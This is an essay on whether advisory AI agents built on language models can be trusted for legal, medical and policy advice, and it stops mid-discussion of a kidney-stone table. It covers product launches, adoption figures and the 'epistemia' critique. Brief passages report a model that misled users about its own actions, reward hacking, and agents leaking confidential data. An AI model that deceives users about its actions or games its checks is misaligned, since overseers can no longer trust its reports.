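# Can AI agents be trusted with legal, medical and policy advice if they rely on correlations?

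## What advisory AI agents are and what developers have staked on them

An advisory AI agent is a program that takes a person's question, looks up relevant material and writes an answer for that person to act on. The question may be whether a contract clause holds, what a blood test means, or how a new rule would affect an industry. AI companies now sell these agents to lawyers, clinicians and policy staff, and to members of the public who have no professional to ask. Critics object that the agents rely on correlations, which are tendencies of things to occur together, whatever the reason. They argue that such an agent cannot judge a source or weigh evidence, and that people should not trust its advice. The strength of this objection depends on how the agents work and how much of each decision their makers leave to a human being.

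### From text prediction to an agent

At the centre of these products sits a large language model, a program that developers train on text to predict what comes next. The text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token that could follow, and the training procedure looks up the one that did follow. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

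$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{all the tokens before it})$$

If a lease reads "the tenant shall pay rent on the first day of each" and the next word is "month", a model that gave "month" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The formula doesn't measure truth, so predicting a common falsehood lowers the penalty as much as predicting a common fact. But a model that predicts law reports and medical textbooks well must have learned something about their subject matter, and the dispute is largely over how much.

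A model trained only to predict text continues whatever a user types, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Grades can come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check such as running code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model behind the company's newest legal product as the result of pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what people intend). There is no automatic check for advice to settle a lawsuit, as there is for a mathematical proof, so the grade has to rest on somebody's opinion of a good answer.

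A language model by itself only outputs text. It becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software that gives it tools. The software lists the available tools, such as a search engine, a database or a word processor, in the text the model receives. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to output its next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer. Vendors call a link to an outside system a connector, and a package of instructions and tools for one kind of job a plugin. Many connectors use a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

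Trellis, a company that sells data on US state trial courts, claims more than 2.5 billion records. The models' general training did not include them. Legal Tech Monitor's *Having Already Launched a Claude Connector, Trellis Extends AI Access* (2026) explains that the company's connector lets a lawyer ask ChatGPT or Anthropic's assistant Claude a question and have the relevant filings and rulings fetched into the conversation. The answer can then rest on those documents, though the model still selects what to request and interprets the results.

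### One question, step by step

In 2025, SCL's *The (Speculative) Rise of AI Agents in Legal* sketched a legal agent that would search a database, retrieve case law, assess its relevance and write a draft, all in a single workflow. For example, a café owner in Ohio might ask whether she can enforce a clause that bars a former manager from working for a rival for two years.

The agent first plans its research by listing smaller questions: which state's law governs the contract, what that law requires of such a clause, and whether the facts fit. It turns each question into database searches. The software loads the opinions it finds, or passages from them, into the model's input, where they shape its next output. The agent then has to choose which opinions to rely on, because hundreds of decisions may discuss similar clauses, but only some bind a court in Ohio, and a later court may have overruled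 the most quotable one. Descrybe, a research service that connects to Claude, lets the agent check how later courts treated a case, find the decisions that cite it and verify a quotation. Finally, the agent drafts a memo and cites an authority for each proposition, meaning the statute, regulation or court decision that supports it.

Some of these steps are easier to check than others. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether the case exists and contains the quoted words. Selection is harder to check because the memo doesn't mention the cases the agent passed over. Errors in early steps also carry into later ones. If the plan assumed Ohio law but the contract names Delaware's, the café owner gets a memo that cites its sources accurately but applies the wrong state's law.

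### Who stands between the draft and the decision

The harm from such a memo depends on who reads it next. When an agent drafts for a lawyer or doctor, that professional reviews the text before anyone relies on it and is responsible for the result. When the agent advises a layperson directly, no professional reviews the advice. When it acts on its own advice, by sending the letter or filing the form, it may do so before anyone has read the text.

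Laypeople can get advice directly from a general chatbot, without a special product. Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (2026) collected complaints from lawyers whose clients arrive with inflated hopes. "ChatGPT is telling them 'You got a killer case,'" one of them, Jochnowitz, said. The lawyers blamed the models' lack of full context, the applicable laws and the history of similar cases. These complaints are weak evidence of how often the advice is bad, because lawyers have a stake in the matter and seldom meet people whom a chatbot correctly told to drop a hopeless claim.

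Newer agents also act for their users. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across applications with little supervision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI takes on Meta with dots agent in autonomous AI push*, users can set rules for when an agent must ask permission, and sensitive steps such as changing a password or permanently deleting data need explicit consent. Many legal actions are also hard to undo but look harmless on a screen, such as sending a polite e-mail that accepts a settlement offer. Protection against those depends on the user having thought to write a rule. The day before the launch, OpenAI decided not to release a more powerful version of Astra because the model too readily misled users about its own actions.

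OpenAI offers buyers some reassurance about the version it sells. Its page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes an internal test on hard cases such as exposing confidential information or sharing a dashboard too widely. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures are relative, so a law firm cannot tell from them how often Astra still leaks a file. OpenAI also lets organisations require human approval before consequential actions.

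### What the companies promise lawyers

On September 17, 2026, OpenAI released Astra for Law, which combines the existing GPT-6 Astra model with a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). The index covers US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses, and new sources are added daily. The case law comes from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Partners built 26 plugins for the launch, and lawyers and legal engineers outside the vendors contributed nine more. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm, already has a tool that compares a new deal with the firm's own negotiating playbooks and proposes edits.

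In *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), OpenAI promises research that goes "from facts to a supported answer", but the product got 54% of questions right on the test OpenAI chose for the launch. For now, OpenAI gives access only to selected firms, so the people who see the drafts work in law. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that legal software vendors, including the start-ups Harvey and Legora, will be able to build on it, so products with other names will use the same system.

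Some of the praise for Astra is for its judgment, which critics say is missing, as well as for search and drafting. Niko Grupen, who heads applied research at Harvey, told Artificial Lawyer (*Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) that the model approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does" and points out unsupported assumptions. A Box executive quoted on OpenAI's site found Astra better at declining to assert what the documents did not support, and over 10% less likely to make confidently incorrect assertions. If the reduction is not much more than 10%, most of the confident errors remain. Neither source is neutral, because Harvey builds on OpenAI's models and OpenAI chose the Box quotation.

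In May 2026 Anthropic released 12 plugins and more than 20 connectors for a wide range of legal work, and Quartz (2026) reported that every existing paying customer could use them. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* describes plugins for different roles. One reviews vendor agreements, another prepares depositions and drafts briefs, and another handles the closing of a merger. Each begins with a short interview about the team's playbook, its appetite for risk and the people to whom it escalates problems. Scheduled tasks can run recurring jobs, such as a weekly check for regulatory changes, without a new request. In the same document, a partner at the London-based law firm Freshfields says the firm is developing workflows with Anthropic to handle multi-step legal tasks "end-to-end".

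The products in Anthropic's package provide for human review in different ways. The commercial plugin escalates difficult contracts to a person, the plugin for legal clinics keeps a queue for the supervisor, and edits in Word appear as tracked changes. Courtroom5, a connected service in the same launch, offers guidance on deadlines and next steps in all 50 states to people who represent themselves, so the person reading the agent's output is also the client. Such people make up roughly 80% of civil litigants, according to the page.

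Microsoft claims the least for its agent. Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word* reports the company's pitch that the agent does the tedious work while lawyers keep the high-impact decisions. Legal Agent works inside Word, where it goes through a contract clause by clause, flags risks, compares versions and proposes tracked edits. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts an AI legal agent inside Word for contract review*, a custom algorithm handles the edits, which leaves less of the work to a language model. Microsoft first offered the agent to members of an early-access programme in the United States and later extended that access worldwide.

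Microsoft is more cautious in its documentation for *Legal Agent* than in its marketing. It describes all output as advisory only and says it has not designed or approved the agent to give legal advice. By default, the agent does not consider jurisdiction. It also does not consult live legal databases or account for recent changes in the law. It can write fluent, plausible text that is legally wrong, and Microsoft warns users not to take fluency or apparent confidence as a sign of accuracy. In effect, Microsoft accepts much of the critics' case about unsupervised use, and sells the agent on the condition that a qualified legal professional reviews any output before a user relies on it.

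Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research database, takes nearly the opposite position. It markets its assistant CoCounsel as "fiduciary-grade", after the legal duty to act in another's interest. In *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis*, Ju calls it AI that "your team can stake its reputation on", referring to the customer's reputation. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters also launched its own model, trained on its legal content, and Google expanded its Gemini Enterprise products for lawyers.

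### Medicine and policy

AI companies have released health products for both patients and professionals. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. Within days, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare for hospitals, insurers and individuals. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, released in 2025, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician reviews.

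For policy work, developers mostly offer general research agents. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced deep research, an agent that browses for many minutes and returns a cited report. OpenAI named policy among its intended fields and offered the citations as a way for readers to check the report. Anthropic's regulatory plugin is related. It monitors new rules, compares them with an organisation's existing policies and tracks the deadlines for public comment. A developer that offers to monitor a rule promises much less than one that offers to forecast its effects, but a user can ask the same model for both.

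### Money and use

Investors expect legal AI companies to be very successful. City AM's *The AI cracks are starting to show at law firms* reports valuations of $11 billion for Harvey and over $5.5 billion for Legora, and says law firms in the City of London have put hundreds of millions of pounds into AI. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) gives combined valuations of $20 billion by October. Reuters' report on dots mentions stock market listings that could value the model makers roughly a hundred times higher, with OpenAI at more than $1 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion. Law is a small part of that, but both companies want the business. Anthropic released its first legal plugin at the end of January 2026, and shares in legal technology companies fell sharply in response in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper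 Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans AI Tools for Finance, Legal in Race With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced plugins for investors, bankers and salespeople in June, with legal ones to follow. OpenAI has since set up a legal business under a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* connects the move to a remark from OpenAI executives that "the model alone is no longer the product".

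Figures for use among lawyers in 2026 run from 28% to 94%, and much of the spread comes from what each survey counted.

| Who answered | What they reported | 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with 20 or more lawyers | Full implementation across several practice areas | 28% | 11% |
| Law firms | The organisation uses generative AI | 41% | 28% |
| Corporate legal departments | The organisation uses generative AI | 47% | 23% |
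| General counsel | Some use within the team | 87% | 44% |
| 543 UK legal professionals | Adoption of generative AI | 94% | not given |

The strictest measure, which reaches 56% among firms with 150 or more lawyers, comes from the rankings publisher Best Lawyers and is reported in Blake's (2026) *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*. The figures for firms and legal departments come from Ju. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* cites the figure for general counsel, from a survey by FTI Consulting and the software company Relativity, and the UK figure is from LexisNexis' *Scaling up*. Most of these organisations sell AI tools to lawyers or profit from their spread. Still, every series with an earlier figure rises steeply. The percentages don't distinguish lawyers who use a chatbot to tidy an e-mail from those who have an agent do the research.

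That distinction probably explains why lawyers can be both heavy and reluctant users. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* describes a slow start for agents in particular, and notes that Anthropic itself described business use of AI as in its infancy in the filing for its stock market listing. Thomson Reuters' *AI Guide for Legal Professionals Foundational Overview* (2026) finds that adoption varies dramatically by firm size, practice area and individual. In Australia, Taylor (2026) reported in *Future of law* that wide adoption had yet to transform legal services. A month later, in *Why trust is the most important aspect of AI adoption*, Taylor (2026) described firms struggling to get their lawyers to trust and use the tools.

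LexisNexis found that worry about inaccurate AI output was rising among UK lawyers even as adoption neared its upper limit. It also found that 81% felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, up from 70% a year before. LexisNexis has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells legal sources, and comfort is a poor measure of accuracy. Bhavisa Patel, who directs technology products at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told the company that lawyers need to check the output against the underlying material, however polished the output looks.

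## The argument that correlations cannot support judgment

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the psychologist Valerio Capraro and the physicist Matjaž Perc argue that even a correct answer from a language model is not a judgment, because nothing in the model assessed whether it was true. This is a stronger claim than lawyers' usual warning to colleagues that polished output may be wrong. The paper gives the critics' case a theory of what language models do and how human judgment differs.

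### The argument in numbered premises

The paper does not number its steps. With the conclusion last, they come to this:

1. Developers train language models to predict text.
2. So the models learn which words go together, not what is true or what causes what.
3. So when a model assesses a claim or a source, its assessment follows wording and reputation, not reliability.
4. Advice deserves trust only if the adviser assesses the evidence.
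5. So a language model's advice does not deserve trust, even when it is accurate.

The second premise is close to the paper's wording that models "do not track truth conditions or causal structure". The third is clearest in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a Scientific American essay by Quattrociocchi, who writes that a model can distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy to earlier patterns in language. The fourth underlies the paper's remark about people who trust machines too much. The three write that calling this a mistake about the machine's merits assumes that the machine could deserve trust, and they deny that a language model could.

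Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a human body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, but most patients would lose confidence in them on learning where they came from. Surely this is partly because patients would expect such a doctor to make bad mistakes. Premise 4 concerns whether some of their distrust would remain if the doctor's record turned out to be excellent, and it needs its own defence.

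The critics' practical advice is milder than their conclusion. Quattrociocchi recommends language models for drafting, summarising and exploring ideas, with human oversight. The paper's advice to regulators is to separate fields where a model's output assists a person from those where it in effect makes the decision. The critics are therefore objecting to agents that give advice with little supervision.

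### Text generation as a walk on a graph

To support the second premise, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk. Picture a network with a point for every token in the model's vocabulary and arrows between the points. Each arrow carries the probability that one token comes next. If the text so far is $c_t = (w_1, \ldots, w_t)$, the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities:

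$$w_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

After "The clause is", a model might give "enforceable" a probability of 0.6 and "void" 0.3. The software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers can adjust how it picks, for instance by lowering a setting called temperature to make likely words even more likely, but no setting depends on whether the clause is actually enforceable. On this view, a conclusion is just the text the model has produced when the sampling stops. Hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact, are not malfunctions, because the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. A larger model estimates the probabilities better but uses them in the same way.

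As a description of the output, this is accurate. It leaves out how the model arrived at 0.6 and 0.3, and the dispute is about exactly that. The rules of probability allow anyone to break any source of text into next-word steps:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

This formula fits the opinions of an excellent Ohio judge and the output of a program that looks up each clause in a faultless table of Ohio law. The program would give "enforceable" a probability of 1 or 0, and its walk would always end at the right answer. The graph picture fits systems that assess truth, so it can't show that a model doesn't. The word "graph" also makes the process sound simpler than it is, because the probabilities depend on the whole text so far, including a forty-page lease the user has pasted in, and not only on the last word.

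### Seven differences between human and machine judgment

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages and pair each with something a language model does. At each stage, they find what they call a fault line.

| Fault line | People, according to the paper | Language models, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
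| Parsing | Take in a situation, with its people, intentions and threats | Cut a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical similarity between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that settle what matters | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models and ask what would have happened otherwise | Depend on surface correlations |
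| Metacognition | Notice doubt, look for errors and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Answer for their judgments, with identity and reputation at stake | Bear no consequences |

A causal model represents what causes what, so it can be used to work out the effect of an action. The paper illustrates several other rows with mistakes that people would rarely make. Given only a transcript, a model may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces, can split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist".

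Some of these differences matter more than others to someone who wants advice. Like a model, a lawyer reviewing a lease starts from text. Fear of death, which the paper lists among the sources of human motivation, adds little to how the lawyer reads a break clause. Having something to lose does matter, because a solicitor who misses a deadline may face a negligence claim and a model will not. But that difference concerns accountability, and it would remain even if the model reasoned perfectly.

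Causality and metacognition are the most relevant to advice, because an adviser has to know what an action would bring about and when to say that the answer is uncertain. On causality, the paper cites experiments in which large language models (LLMs) did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relations. On metacognition, it states that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." This treats producing words as making a judgment. A model must output some words, but they can be "I can't tell without seeing the contract", which gives the client no judgment on the clause. The paper argues that such phrases are only wording and reflect no inner state of confidence. Researchers can still check whether the wording is informative by comparing how often a model is wrong when it expresses doubt and when it doesn't.

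### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result *epistemia*, in which plausible wording replaces an assessment of the evidence. A search engine gives users a list of documents to compare, but a language model gives them one finished answer, so they feel they know something without having weighed any evidence. The researchers argue that this harm occurs even when the answer is correct, and they expect it to grow as models improve because better answers are more persuasive. They see search tools and databases as only partial remedies, which may worsen the harm by making the output seem more authoritative.

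The two accounts of epistemia disagree about its cause. According to the paper, it is "not a psychological quirk" and arises from the architecture of the systems. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". A firm could treat a flaw in interpretation by showing sources beside each claim and requiring someone to open them, but if the cause is the architecture, no way of reading the output would make it a judgment.

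Epistemia also can't serve as separate evidence against the models. A client who accepts a barrister's two-line opinion hasn't weighed the case either, and nobody objects, because the barrister has. To show that someone who relies on a language model is worse off, the critics must first show that the model didn't weigh the case, so their argument still depends on premises 2 and 3.

The paper proposes testing whether a system asks for missing information, whether its conclusions respond to interventions and not just to associations, whether they survive when familiar correlations break, and whether it holds back when it should. These are good tests, and a buyer of legal software would want the results. But the paper also says that epistemia persists when outputs are "accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right.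 If a system could pass on accuracy and calibration and still have the defect, it is hard to see what result would lead the three to withdraw their claim.

### Three meanings of "relies on correlations"

Much of the trouble with this argument comes from the phrase "rely on correlations", which can mean three things. It may refer to the training objective, meaning that developers rewarded the model for predicting which words follow which. It may refer to the internal computation, meaning that the model reaches an answer by matching patterns of words rather than, say, by applying a rule to facts. Or it may refer to cues, the features of a source or report that may affect how far a reader believes it, such as its track record or wording. In that last sense, the complaint is that the model's answer depends on a famous name or a confident tone when it should depend on reliability.

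In the previous section, an agent told an Ohio café owner that she can enforce the clause against her former manager. The model's training certainly included prediction, but the model may have applied Ohio's test to her facts, or it may have matched her question to others that sounded similar. Her lawyer could test which cues the agent follows without examining the model's internals. The lawyer could change the name of the court on one of the opinions, then restore it and rewrite the opinion in clumsy prose. If the advice changes with the court but not with the prose, the agent is following the right cue, however it was trained. Conversely, a programmer could write a simple tool that ranks cases by how often other cases cite them. It would have no training objective, but it would rely entirely on reputation.

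Following a correlation is often sensible. Doctors treat a raised level of the protein troponin in the blood as a sign of heart damage, although kidney disease can also raise it. The trouble comes from spurious correlations, which help prediction in one setting but fail when the setting changes, and a good adviser notices when it has changed.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues move between these meanings without saying so. They start with a fact about training, that it extracts statistical regularities from text, and draw a conclusion about computation, that the models contain no representation of the world. They also go from cues to computation when they report that models fall for spurious associations and make mistakes on unfamiliar causal questions, and conclude that models do not construct causal models. But these failures show only that a model had no adequate causal model for those questions,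 or did not use it. In an essay, Quattrociocchi sums up the whole argument as "Where a human judges, a model correlates", after describing an experiment in which models rated news sources and gave reasons that reflected patterns of language. That experiment is evidence about cues, and perhaps about how models write justifications.

In *Of Logic and Lawyers*, a Mind Matters essay on whether AI could replace lawyers, Harvey Mudd College computer scientist George Montañez argues from examples of AI failure. In his main example, ChatGPT advised someone to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, and identified the problem only after the user asked how the car would get washed if it was still at home. Montañez attributes the mistake to the fact that people who ask whether to walk or drive usually care about distance, which seems right. He then argues that the same mechanism produces the model's failures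 and its successes. This is trivially true in the sense that the same network does the same kind of arithmetic in both cases. But a student also uses the same brain to solve one problem by algebra and guess the answer to the next from its appearance, so a shared mechanism in this sense doesn't show that the model reaches its right and wrong answers by the same method. Elsewhere in the essay, Montañez concedes that single examples are weak evidence about mechanisms and that controlled experiments are much better.

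### Whether training on text limits a model to word associations

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. The training procedure scores a model's predictions and leaves open how the model makes them. Suppose a model reads judgments of an appeal court up to the words "The appeal is", and has to predict "dismissed" or "allowed". Suppose also that 70% of appeals fail. A model that has learned only this percentage gives "dismissed" a probability of 0.7 every time, and its average penalty is

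$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 has a penalty of about 0.05. Training favours whatever change lowers the penalty. The model could learn to work out whether the trial judge made an error of law, or it could learn that this court tends to compliment a lawyer's argument shortly before rejecting it. If both methods predict equally well, they get the same penalty, and only cases without the compliment will distinguish them.

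Critics have good reason to be suspicious, since a model may well learn to rely on a phrase that gives away the answer before it learns to judge the case itself. But this doesn't prove that a model can't learn to judge. People can do geometry, even though natural selection rewarded their ancestors only for leaving descendants.

Premise 1 is also out of date as a full account of training. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from results that a program can check, such as mathematical answers, working code and formal proofs. For a task $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that make the average reward as high as possible:

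$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

In the simplest case, $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Two proofs that read equally well can now receive different rewards, so correctness is directly part of the objective. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discuss the older method of training on human ratings, and say that it merely adjusts statistical tendencies. Training on checked results also adjusts statistical tendencies, but the tendency being adjusted is the model's tendency to be right. However, a model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking.

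People also judge by association. The best evidence for this in the debate comes from the critics, who use it to explain why users believe fluent machines. They cite a mock trial in which jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert, and research showing that people take ease of reading as a sign of accuracy. These are the kind of cues that models rely on, according to premise 3. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is "slow, imperfect, and biased", but they point out that the world, other people and institutions help correct human errors. That is a fair point about correction, but developers can also build correction into an agent.

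Montañez instead answers in Mind Matters that a person who takes a statistical shortcut has stopped reasoning for the moment, while a language model has only shortcuts. He adds that anyone who replies that humans never reason validly undercuts their own argument. He is right about that, but comparing models with people doesn't require that claim. It requires only that a mind could use shortcuts on some questions and valid inference on others, so that seeing it take a shortcut doesn't show whether it can reason validly elsewhere. To argue that models have only shortcuts, Montañez borrows a distinction from the writer C. S. Lewis between a model's outputs, which follow from causes, and rational conclusions, which follow from logical grounds. But a computer that checks proofs also runs on causes, namely electrical currents, and its designers arranged them so that it accepts a step only when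 the step follows from its grounds.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Such checkers were the hardest case for the critics' theory, because sounding right does not help a proof pass. Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can verify. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a machine can confirm each one without relying on expertise or persuasion.

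On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proof at Imperial College London, reports in the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the release contained 722 papers, around 45% of them with Lean code. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to $n$ never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of $n$.

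Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Aaronson (2026) had recalled the day before, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Two of the checkers address this worry because they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. In his title, Aaronson pokes fun at "stochastic parrots", a phrase for language models from a 2021 paper that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite in support of their view.

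These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn only which words go together. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, so the models could not have copied a proof from their training text. A long proof also requires very high accuracy, because one wrong step can invalidate it. If each step independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, a proof of 10,000 steps would be entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts.

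When an agent writes proofs, Lean rejects the steps that only looked plausible, and the agent uses the error messages to try again. A critic can therefore argue that Lean did the judging. But the agent still has to propose the good steps. With ten possible moves at each of a hundred steps, there are $10^{100}$ routes through a proof, and an agent with no sense of which were promising would never finish.

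More than half of OpenAI's papers, roughly 400, came without Lean code. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of those over a sign error. The low number is weak evidence, since mathematicians have not checked them all. Still, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who have spent years on formal proof and are wary of the rush to formalize everything, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026).

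The models deserve more credit in some cases than in others. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone. Alpöge's own account of the Riemann proof, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, is that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

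The start-up Axiom Math had its AI translate into Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Those papers had the reputation that comes with passing peer review, but the system did not accept them on that basis, partly because it was working in Lean.

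Some mathematicians reject the new proofs for a reason that resembles the concern about epistemia. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted a few hours before the certification, objected that no human understands the proof or can answer for it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs once gave each reader reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, and that a formal proof nobody can follow does not. Buzzard, who accepts such proofs once they pass the right tests, said of this one that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". These objections don't support premise 2, because the complaint that people have been left out of the reasoning assumes that there was reasoning.

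The proofs don't bear on the other half of the premise, which is about causes. A theorem about primes involves no causes, witnesses, or sources that might be mistaken or lying. A system could be excellent at deduction and still misjudge whether a drug caused a recovery or whether a website is deceptive.

### No Lean for a lease

Critics would probably reply that law, medicine and policy have no such checker. No program can confirm that an Ohio court will uphold the café owner's clause. Without a checker, a legal answer can be rewarded in training because the grader finds it persuasive, and when a client uses the agent, nothing catches a plausible mistake before the client acts on it. The critics would then be arguing that models can learn to judge, but do so dependably only where a checker has penalized plausible errors. This argument is better than the original, and it gives up the claim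 that training on text rules out judgment.

Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasts, disputes the division the reply relies on in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skill carries over from tasks with clear answers. Todd estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check tasks, and thinks people mistake this lag for a failure to improve. That counts against the claim that models will never judge well outside mathematics, but for a client who needs advice this month, it matters more that models are currently worse at these tasks.

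Todd is right that this is a matter of degree, and the degree varies within each profession. Software can verify a citation or confirm that a dose falls within the published range. A court may decide whether two years is a reasonable length for the café owner's clause only long after she has acted, or never. The effects of a rent cap or a new tax are even harder to check, because they take years to appear and nobody can observe the same city without the measure.

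Even a perfect checker cannot tell whether it was given the right statement to check. Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the equation holds when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only a reader who knows what Fermat meant will see that it is the wrong statement. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean could easily have assumed so. In legal work, finding the right question is often most of the job, and an agent that researches Ohio law for a Delaware contract has answered the wrong question.

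## Whether language models can reason about cause and effect

People ask for advice because they have to decide what to do, so an adviser needs to know what each choice would cause. Suppose the Ohio café owner learns that employers who send a former employee a threatening letter usually get a settlement. This may be because employers with strong cases send more letters. If so, a letter from her could achieve nothing, since her case is weak. Letters and settlements would be correlated in the records whether or not the letters caused the settlements. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that language models learn correlations of this kind but no causal structure. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 do not affect this claim.

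### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns how often $Y$ happened in the cases where $X$ happened, or $P(Y \mid X)$. The next is intervention, which concerns how often $Y$ would happen if somebody made $X$ happen. Pearl writes this as $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$. The two quantities differ for barometers and rain, because a falling barometer predicts rain but pushing the needle down doesn't cause it.

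The third level is counterfactual reasoning, which means taking what actually happened and working out what would have happened if something had been different. Lawyers often need it, since a patient who sues over a late diagnosis usually has to show that an earlier one would have changed the outcome. *METER* (2026) tests models on 4,145 short texts, using the same passage for questions about discovering causes, intervening and imagining alternatives. In one question, the model has to work out that a procedure to open a blocked artery will restore blood flow.

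### The kidney-stone figures

A 1986 study compared two treatments for kidney stones in 700 patients. Treatment A was open surgery and treatment B was a keyhole procedure.

| Successful treatments | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

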